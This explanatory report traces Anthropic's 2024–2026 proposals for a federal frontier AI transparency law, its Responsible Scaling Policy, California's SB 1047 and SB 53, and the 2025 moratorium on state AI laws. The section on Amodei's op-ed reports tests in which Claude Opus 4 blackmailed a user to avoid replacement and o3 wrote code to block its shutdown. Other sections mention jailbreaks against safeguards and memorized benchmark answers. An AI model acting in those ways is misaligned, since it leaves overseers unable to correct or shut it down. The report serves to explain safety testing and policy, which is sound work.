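# Anthropic's proposals for a federal frontier AI transparency standard

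## What did Anthropic propose, and what came before it?

Since October 2024, Anthropic, the San Francisco AI company that develops the Claude models, has asked the US government to make the largest AI developers disclose how they deal with the most dangerous things their models might do. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) sets out the core of the request. Large developers would have to publish a policy, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework, on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they would also have to publish a summary of their tests and the results. Lying about whether they follow their own policy would become illegal.

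The proposal does not set a standard for how safe a model must be or list tests that developers must run. Anthropic left these out on purpose, arguing that test methods go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do more harm than good. It described the scheme as an interim step for the months or years before industry, government and academia agree on safety standards.

### Frontier models and system cards

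A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no fixed technical meaning, and models that were at the frontier in 2024 no longer are. A statute needs a more precise definition, so legislators usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers know it before they run any safety tests, but it only roughly tracks what a model can do. Anthropic expected that dangerous models might one day need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

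*The case for targeted regulation*, the October 2024 post that began Anthropic's campaign, argues for regulating AI models themselves rather than the uses people make of them. Companies offer chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT as fully general products, and no regulator can list every use in advance. The same model that writes code for one customer could, in principle, help another build a weapon. The underlying model also takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips to produce, so it is the easiest point in the chain to find and watch.

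A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, summarising how it tested the model, what it found and what safeguards it applied. Anthropic issues one with each new family of models. Anthropic says its cards cover benchmark performance, known limitations, some information on training, and the results of safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The cards can also disclose uncertainty. In those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from using the models. Developers first published system cards voluntarily, but California and New York now require them by law.

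### Federal and state law

Anthropic wanted Congress to set the rule, which raises the question of what happens to state laws. Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate AI companies. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject. Overriding state law in either way is called preemption.

A federal transparency standard could set either a floor or a ceiling for state law. A floor lets states require more than the federal rule, as many do with the minimum wage. A ceiling prevents this. For the riskiest medical devices, for example, states cannot add their own safety requirements to the federal ones. If the transparency standard were a floor, California could go on to require outside audits of AI developers, but if it were a ceiling, no state could require developers to do more on the subject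 than publish a policy and some test results.

In October 2024 Anthropic said federal legislation would be ideal because it would apply uniformly across the country, could draw on the federal government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the US position in talks with other countries. But the company doubted that Congress would move fast enough, so it also wanted to pursue state laws as a backstop, accepting that a federal law might later preempt them. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have preempted state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* op-ed and argued for federal transparency standards instead, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years*.

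### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Under its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, Anthropic was already doing much of what it wanted to see in law. The policy addresses the difficulty of writing rules for risks that do not exist yet but could arrive quickly. When Anthropic wrote the first version, language models were essentially chat interfaces. Anthropic (2026) observed when announcing the third version that they could now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

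The original solution was a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a defined level of capability, the company had to apply stricter safeguards. A model well short of the threshold needed no extra safeguards. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for its models until May 2025, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because nobody could yet tell what such models would need.

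One threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined it as the ability to give significant help to people with only a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, making or deploying such weapons. A model that reaches it must have ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic described these when it first switched them on:

- On the deployment side, separate AI models called classifiers read what users type and what the main model writes, in real time, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. The main target is the "universal jailbreak", a method of attack that gets past the safeguards consistently and draws out long chains of dangerous instructions.
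- On the security side, more than 100 controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without any classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. The weights are a very large file, so copying them out should take long enough for someone to notice.

The first model to get these protections was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. This is the one clear example of the if-then mechanism in use, and Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some test tasks that stand in for weapons work, and the policy also called for the higher standard when the company could not yet show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution and kept open the option of removing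 it if further testing showed it was unnecessary.

Anthropic had the same problem with later models. By February 2026 they passed most of the quick biology tests Anthropic could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. This was one of the reasons for version 3.0 of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, called it the policy's most significant update so far. The earlier policy had included a commitment to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready.

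The newer structure separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, lists capability thresholds in a table, with the company's own plans and its recommendations for all frontier developers beside each one. For the basic chemical and biological weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that every developer present a strong argument that its model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version also requires regular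 Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from the company's models, and a public list of safety goals against which Anthropic grades itself.

### Voluntary promises and a prototype for law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first RSP, and by July 2025 Anthropic was also listing Microsoft among the companies with such an approach. Governments had also sought promises from AI companies. Anthropic has cited the voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023, those made at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year, the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024.

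All of these were voluntary, and none carried its own legal penalty. A company could decline to join, and it could rewrite its policy at any time. Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but version 3.0 was a major revision, and Anthropic needed no outside approval to make it.

In the October 2024 post, Anthropic wrote that policies like the RSP are "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it". Anthropic argued from a year's experience that its own policy worked. It said the policy had led it to hire for security and safety testing ahead of need and had become part of its product planning, and it was convinced that other companies could comply and stay competitive. This is Anthropic's account of its own policy, and in the same month it listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the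 policy. For instance, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do.

Anthropic had found these lapses itself, judged that they posed minimal risk, and chosen to report them. But the October post pointed out that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any AI company was keeping to its policy, or what its tests had shown. Anthropic therefore wanted a law to require companies to have and publish such policies, to publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and to provide some mechanism for checking that the statements were accurate. It also warned that transparency alone would not be enough, because a company could declare very weak practices. It said the law should give companies a reason to write good policies, perhaps by naming the threats a policy must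 address or by setting standards for it. Anthropic said it was uncertain which mechanism would work best.

The July 2025 framework adopted the demand for publication almost entirely. It kept part of the second idea by naming risks that every policy must cover. Developers would certify their own compliance instead of undergoing an outside check, and the ban on false statements would apply to that certification. For companies that already published these documents, the main change would be that they could no longer stop when their models became more powerful.

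### The documents, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic returned to the proposal three more times. In December 2025 it published the compliance document required by SB 53, California's new transparency law for frontier developers, and asked Congress for a national equivalent. It followed with the *Advanced AI Framework* in June 2026, and said in the accompanying summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates attacked the draft, and Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

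| Date | Document | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Post on targeted regulation, Anthropic | Published safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to verify them |
| June 2025 | Amodei's *New York Times* op-ed, via Slashdot | Federal transparency standards instead of a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules |
| July 2025 | Transparency framework, Anthropic | Published safety policy, system cards, ban on false statements about compliance |
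| December 2025 | Restatement before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic | The July framework as a national standard, plus a ban on punishing employees who raise concerns |
| June 2026 | *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic | Transparency duties, independent evaluators, government authority to block or deter dangerous models |
| October 2026 | Leaked draft bill, via Stanciuc | Registered evaluators, power to block a model through a federal court in narrow cases, preemption of some state AI laws |

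## Why did Anthropic say in October 2024 that governments had eighteen months?

Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on 31 October 2024. A month earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a law on catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic wrote that governments should act within eighteen months, because the window for preventing these risks was "closing fast". That put the deadline at the end of April 2026.

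### The argument

Anthropic argued first that models were improving quickly. Over the previous year they had become much better at mathematics, science and coding, and Anthropic saw further progress in systems that AI companies had not yet made public. Because these skills are general, the same gains could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and a model might also do harm that nobody intended. About a year earlier, Anthropic had warned that real risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons might arrive within two to three years. By October 2024, it thought they were substantially closer.

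Legislation takes time, and Anthropic expected governments that waited to end up with badly designed, "knee-jerk" rules that held back progress and still failed to prevent harm. It did not say what would provoke such rules, but a disaster is the obvious candidate. Anthropic wanted governments to avoid that outcome by writing narrow rules calmly beforehand.

The earlier warning was probably the one Anthropic's chief executive gave to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether language models could help with the harder steps in making a biological weapon. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them. The April 2026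 deadline falls towards the end of that range, which runs from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic never explained how it arrived at eighteen months, so the figure is best taken as a rough estimate.

In 2023, Amodei wanted Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release, and he accepted that this might slow AI development considerably. Fifteen months later, Anthropic thought the danger was nearer but wanted a lighter law. It had given its reasons in an August 2024 letter to Newsom about SB 1047. Anthropic (2024) argued that rapid progress makes regulation both urgent and hard to write, since methods for reducing the risks are still research problems. It preferred rules that require a company to have a safety process without dictating what is in it. It thought stricter rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense once best practices had settled, perhaps in two to three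 years.

### The evidence and where the scores stand now

For coding, Anthropic relied on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 real software issues from 12 popular open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of an issue and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes the tests used for the original human fix. Anthropic cited a rise from 1.96% of issues solved (Claude 2, October 2023) to 13.5% (Devin, a coding agent, March 2024) and then 49% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024).

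The first and last of these figures come from different tests. Claude 2 attempted the full set, using files picked by a simple search program that often missed every file that needed changing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had judged solvable. According to Anthropic, it also worked as an agent that could open files, run code and try again. Some of the rise therefore came from a fairer test and better tools, but probably not most of it, because Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% of the problems when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files.

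Scores have since risen much higher and become harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave the best result in February 2026 as 80.9%, and in April Anthropic reported 93.9% for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark by then. Software engineers had reviewed 138 problems for OpenAI that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that scores well above 84% must have passed some that the reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible. Models may have memorized some of the answers, since every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their published fixes.

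OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the problems were broken. The trend Anthropic pointed to in 2024 continued, but these two benchmarks can no longer measure it well.

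For science, Anthropic used GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough, and skilled people from other fields got only 34% right after more than half an hour online. Anthropic quoted scores on the 198-question "Diamond" subset. The best model got 38.8% in November 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 59.4% in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1 got 77.3% that September, compared with 81.2% for human experts.

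Anthropic called Diamond the hardest section of GPQA, which is true mainly for non-experts. The benchmark's makers selected questions that experts tended to get right and most other people got wrong, so experts do better on Diamond than on the full set, where they scored 65%. Other sources set the expert baseline lower. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (2026) uses 70%, which o1 had already passed when Anthropic wrote its post. Two years after the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 scored 92%, so the choice of baseline no longer mattered. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an independent audit that found the large majority of the Diamond questions valid, so GPQA has held up better than the coding tests. But it is still an exam, and a high score does not show that a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

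Anthropic also cited evidence from the UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which had tested five publicly available models in May 2024. In *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (AISI, 2024), the institute asked the models more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions and compared their answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Anthropic quoted the conclusion that models could provide "expert-level knowledge about biology and chemistry", with several answering about as well as people with PhDs.

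The same tests gave less alarming results for cyberattacks. The best models solved more than half of a set of security puzzles for high-school students but made little progress on puzzles for university students. None of the models succeeded at software tasks that would take a skilled engineer more than four hours. Anthropic did not mention these results and relied instead on its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities and had found that models could already help with a broad range of hacking tasks. Anthropic also left out a finding that would have helped its case. With fairly simple attacks on the models' safeguards, AISI got answers to almost every harmful question within five attempts.

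Anthropic conceded that for weapons the "uplift" from a frontier model, meaning the help it gives beyond existing software and the internet, was still relatively small. This admission was important because uplift is closer to the actual danger than any exam score. Anthropic added that uplift was growing rapidly, and later testing supports this. By December 2025 AISI found that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions. It also measured uplift directly, and found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had a model as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. That is no longer a small advantage over the internet, though a feasible plan is still a long way from a weapon.

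### What Anthropic wanted from a law

Anthropic said that any law should provide transparency with some means of verification, incentives for good safety practices, and simplicity. It had already raised the first two in its August letter, where it was more specific about incentives, suggesting stricter liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, or rules on insurance. In October it mentioned indirect incentives only in general terms and gave more space to what regulators could do directly, such as comparing companies' policies and holding companies to account if their policies were obviously below the standard of the best.

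Simplicity meant that a law should be easy for companies to understand and should impose no burden that did not help to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic's concern was partly political. It thought support for preventing catastrophes would suffer if people came to associate safety rules with pointless paperwork. In the August letter, it blamed much of the opposition to SB 1047 on supporters who had recognised this problem too late. Anthropic accepted that regulation would have a cost, but wanted that cost to be small and manageable and the reduction in risk to be large. It also said that its own safety research had often been useful for building better AI.

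Verifying companies' statements makes regulation less simple, because it adds inspectors, procedures and disputes. In August, Anthropic had objected to parts of SB 1047's audit system on roughly these grounds. The October post asked for "some mechanism" for verification but did not describe one, which left the conflict with simplicity unresolved.

Anthropic argued that the law should regulate models rather than their uses, but it allowed a partial exception. Where a business builds its own product on a model, rules for that use may be sensible, though most such products still let customers write to the model, so a customer can in principle ask it for anything. Anthropic also wanted the law to neither favour nor penalise open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and said tests should determine how much risk each one carries.

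Claude Mythos Preview later provided a good example of why regulation should apply to models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to attack software. Its ability to do so came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at repairing software. A rule for AI products sold as hacking tools would not have covered it. Regulating models still leaves other problems to other laws. Anthropic set aside deepfakes and child safety, saying it was addressing risks that existing regulation handled badly and that appear in models trained with a great deal of computing power.

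### The complaint about SB 1047

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, complained in response to the post that Anthropic had not backed SB 1047 more fully. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols and to be honest about them, which is close to what Anthropic was now requesting. It would also have required audits, and courts would have considered the quality of a company's protocols when deciding whether it was liable for harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers. California's later law, SB 53, applies only to developers.

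Anthropic had first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Legislators adopted many of its proposed amendments, and in an August letter Anthropic told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this and did not ask him to sign the bill. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and thought the whistleblower protections were too broad.

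In October Anthropic said that it had been positive about the bill overall, and that the bill had failed to win over a critical mass of stakeholders. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint has some merit, because Anthropic was one of the most important of those stakeholders and had stopped short of endorsing the bill. A month after the veto it was telling governments to hurry. Nobody can know whether a plain endorsement would have changed Newsom's mind. Harsher critics have accused the company of watering the bill down and even of trying to kill it. Anthropic did get the bill weakened. The original would have created a new state body with power to issue detailed guidance and enforce it before any harm occurred, and the amended version dropped that body. But the letter does not look like an attempt to kill the bill, because it says the remaining burdens were probably manageable.

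Anthropic was less guarded in September 2025, when it endorsed SB 53. It still preferred a federal law but argued that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025).

### How the deadline fared

The eighteen months rested on a forecast about risk and a forecast about politics, and they did not fare equally well.

The cyberattack risk emerged within the eighteen months. On 7 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 further organisations, so that they could find and repair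 flaws first.

Carlini and colleagues described how Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working attack by morning. They also tested the model on a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

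Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, but the UK's AISI independently reached a similar view. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target.

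Within a month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of the institute's attack simulations. AISI had underestimated how fast models were improving. In November 2025 it calculated that their cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models then beat that trend by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

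The forecast for biological weapons is harder to judge. Anthropic had been unable to rule out the danger since Claude Opus 4, and the British results show that AI gave novices real help. But Anthropic's chief executive was still writing in June 2026, near the end of the time range he had given in his Senate testimony, that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones. By his own account, the danger he had stressed most in 2023 had not fully arrived.

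Anthropic was right to doubt Congress, which had passed no law on frontier AI by the end of April 2026, and right that states might have to go first. By then, California's SB 53 was in force, New York had enacted its RAISE Act, and the European Union had a code of practice for general-purpose models. The two state laws mainly required disclosure. Anthropic itself chose to hold back Mythos Preview, and no federal statute would have let the government stop a less cautious company from releasing a similar model.

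There is little evidence so far to support the prediction of hasty rules. By the deadline, there had been no catastrophe of the kind Anthropic feared and no resulting rush of bad legislation, and Congress had delayed legislating.

Anthropic never defined the window, so whether it closed depends on what the company meant. If it meant the time governments had to put binding safety rules in place before models became dangerous, then for cyberattacks the window had closed in the United States by April 2026. If it meant the time left to pass any useful law, the window was still open. Anthropic evidently agreed, since it sent Congress a longer and stricter proposal six weeks later.

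## Why did Anthropic offer a federal standard instead of a freeze on state laws?

Less than seven months after Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, the House of Representatives voted to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's agenda. Anthropic shared the main worry behind the moratorium, that AI companies would face fifty sets of conflicting rules. But the company had been counting on the states to act if Congress was slow, and the moratorium would have prevented that until 2035. Amodei therefore proposed that Congress write a disclosure rule for the leading AI developers, which could then replace similar state laws.

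### What the moratorium would have done

The House text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term was broad, covering any process based on AI, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the moratorium could stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms, self-driving vehicles and the models behind utility rates.

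Under the freeze's exceptions, states could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy and enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The drafters also tried to protect general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but the exception was clumsily worded and, read literally, covered such a law only if its main purpose was also to make AI easier to deploy. A state law that made developers publish a safety policy would normally not have qualified, because the text listed "documentation" among the requirements that states could not impose. States therefore could not have enforced their own versions of what Anthropic was asking Congress for unless they made violations a crime.

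The bill passed the House by 215 votes to 214 with the moratorium intact, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, wrote afterwards that she would have voted no "if I had known this was in there", PolitiFact reported.

Senate Republicans had to change the design because they were using reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills, and the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband networks, and required any state that took a share to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing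 in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* described this as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states".

Cantwell concluded that the same text put the whole $42.45 billion broadband programme at risk. The states had been promised their money but had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. She argued that the new conditions would apply when they did. Utah, for example, had $317 million waiting and a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing the law to release the money, even if it wanted none of the new $500 million. The Senate parliamentarian cleared the provision after the committee specified that it would not tie all of the broadband money to the moratorium, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

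### The case for a freeze

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. OpenAI and Google also pushed for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

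Supporters of a freeze mainly argued that complying with many different laws would be expensive and that small companies would suffer most. In statements gathered in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a patchwork of laws would "hit the hardest on small businesses", and a startup group, the American Innovators Network, called it "a complete barrier to entry". The venture capital firm a16z likewise argued that larger companies can absorb the cost more easily.

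Some supporters were worried about state rules for frontier models in particular. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said companies had found the patchwork of state privacy laws "manageable" because those laws share many concepts, but he expected state AI laws to have less in common. Some of the state bills dealt with national security, and he thought separate frontier rules in each state would be "really damaging", IAPP reported.

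Supporters also feared that the United States would fall behind China. Cruz's committee argued that the country that leads in AI will shape the century, and that one state "should not have the power to set AI rules for the entire country". The second argument has some merit. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, so its legislature can in practice regulate a national industry, while voters in other states have no say in what it decides.

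A more modest argument for the moratorium was that it would give lawmakers more time. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it a compromise that "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast". The Consumer Technology Association thought a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. Anthropic had little reason to object to this aim, since it had warned against hasty and badly designed rules in October 2024, but it doubted that Congress would use the time.

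### Amodei's essay

Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the moratorium by 30 May, when Albergotti (2025) reported the effort in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June, the same day Cruz's committee released its text.

Amodei began with a test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's newest model. The model had access to a user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair. When the user said a newer model would soon replace it, Claude threatened to forward the evidence to his wife unless he changed his plans. Amodei also mentioned a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote code to prevent its own shutdown, and a Google report that its Gemini model was getting close to being able to help with cyberattacks.

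Amodei compared the blackmail test to testing a plane in a wind tunnel, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025). Both are meant to find dangerous behaviour before the public is exposed to it. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason in *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* that the test was "very contrived", since nobody has to ask an AI system's permission to turn it off. This is a fair objection to treating the test as a forecast, but Amodei was using it mainly to argue for disclosure, which it supports better. People outside Anthropic knew about the result because the company had chosen to publish it, and no federal law would have stopped it from withholding the result.

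Amodei called the motives behind the moratorium understandable and said he was "sympathetic" to worries about a patchwork of state laws and about China. But he objected that ten years was far too long for a technology that he thought could fundamentally change the world within two. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him describing the result as "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

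Instead of a freeze, Amodei wanted the White House and Congress to agree on a transparency standard. Developers of the most capable models would have to adopt policies for testing them, and publish on their websites how they tested for serious risks and what they did about those risks before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did much of this voluntarily, but Amodei argued that they might have less reason to continue as their models became more powerful, so the law should require it. Congress could then use the companies' disclosures to decide whether to do more.

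CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Amodei accepted narrow state disclosure rules that would give way once Congress passed a national standard. States could then not require more transparency than the federal standard did. The accounts of the essay in The Hill and CryptoSlate don't make clear what he wanted to happen to a state law that went beyond disclosure, for example by requiring outside audits.

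### Would a disclosure rule have solved the patchwork problem?

A single national rule would have helped companies that build frontier models a good deal. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from air travel to genetically modified food. They concluded that the case for federal rules is strongest in a truly national market, and that AI model development is one. A developer spends a great deal on building a model and then sells the same product everywhere, so it gains from a single rule and its customers lose little. They thought transparency was a good place for Congress to start legislating, and perhaps to start preempting state law.

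But most state AI laws were about other things. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024:

- Twenty-two states passed laws against AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented.
- Seventeen restricted the use of AI in political advertising or made advertisers disclose it.
- Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen funded research programmes.
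- Only Colorado placed broad duties on developers, covering AI used for decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and health care.

Supporters of preemption cited Colorado's law as their main example of a burdensome state rule. Even Jared Polis, the governor who had signed it, backed the pause on state laws, according to S&P Global. Amodei's standard, which applied to frontier models, would have left the Colorado law in place. A startup that sold software for screening job applicants would have had the same state paperwork as before.

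Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which supported the moratorium, made a similar objection in Reason. He thought Amodei was wrong to expect the states to pass only light disclosure rules, because the leading state proposals included audits, algorithm assessments and in some cases criminal penalties. Mittelsteadt agreed with Amodei about a national transparency rule, calling it "absolutely the way to go", but objected to the interim period, because fifty state transparency laws would be a burden and might leave the public with a less clear picture of the models.

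The patchwork was smaller than some supporters suggested. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute spoke of more than 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up across the nation", but Rossen's figure of 1,000 was for proposed bills. Most bills fail; in 2024, according to Albergotti, about 600 AI bills produced about 100 laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that conflicting rules for model developers were plausible but had not yet appeared. Three states were considering bills on the most advanced models. The bills' transparency requirements were largely alike, though New York's would also have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of disaster.

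A federal standard on catastrophic risks also could not have replaced the other state laws that the moratorium threatened. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) sorted these laws into five areas: consumer protection, government use of AI, children's online safety, transparency and accountability for developers and users of AI, and harms from generative AI. Haykel wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the moratorium. Cruz's committee responded to such concerns by saying that "tech-neutral" laws on privacy or child safety would survive. But that would not have protected laws written specifically for AI, such as Utah's.

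Amodei's proposal would not have frozen these state laws, so it did not need to replace them. The difficulty arises if Congress demands a wider freeze in exchange for a transparency rule. *Be It Enacted*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, later offered a draft law that combined a transparency requirement with a three-year bar on new state AI laws about pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Such a bargain gives companies more relief than Amodei's version, but people would lose possible protections on four subjects in return for information about a fifth.

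History partly supports Amodei's preference for a federal standard over a freeze. Congress has rarely overridden state law without supplying a federal rule, and Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private companies or people involved. They also found that Congress tends to act when an industry fears a growing number of state laws more than a single federal one. Food manufacturers began lobbying for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own. Carmakers came to support national emissions standards only after other states threatened to follow California. A ten-year freeze would have removed this pressure by giving AI companies the relief they wanted, leaving them little reason to accept a federal rule. This seems a better argument against the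 moratorium than the blackmail test.

### How the Senate removed it

The moratorium's main obstacle was opposition from Republicans. Republican senators Rand Paul, Ron Johnson, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn were among its fiercest opponents, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws and some disliked the threat to broadband grants. Outside Congress, the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy.

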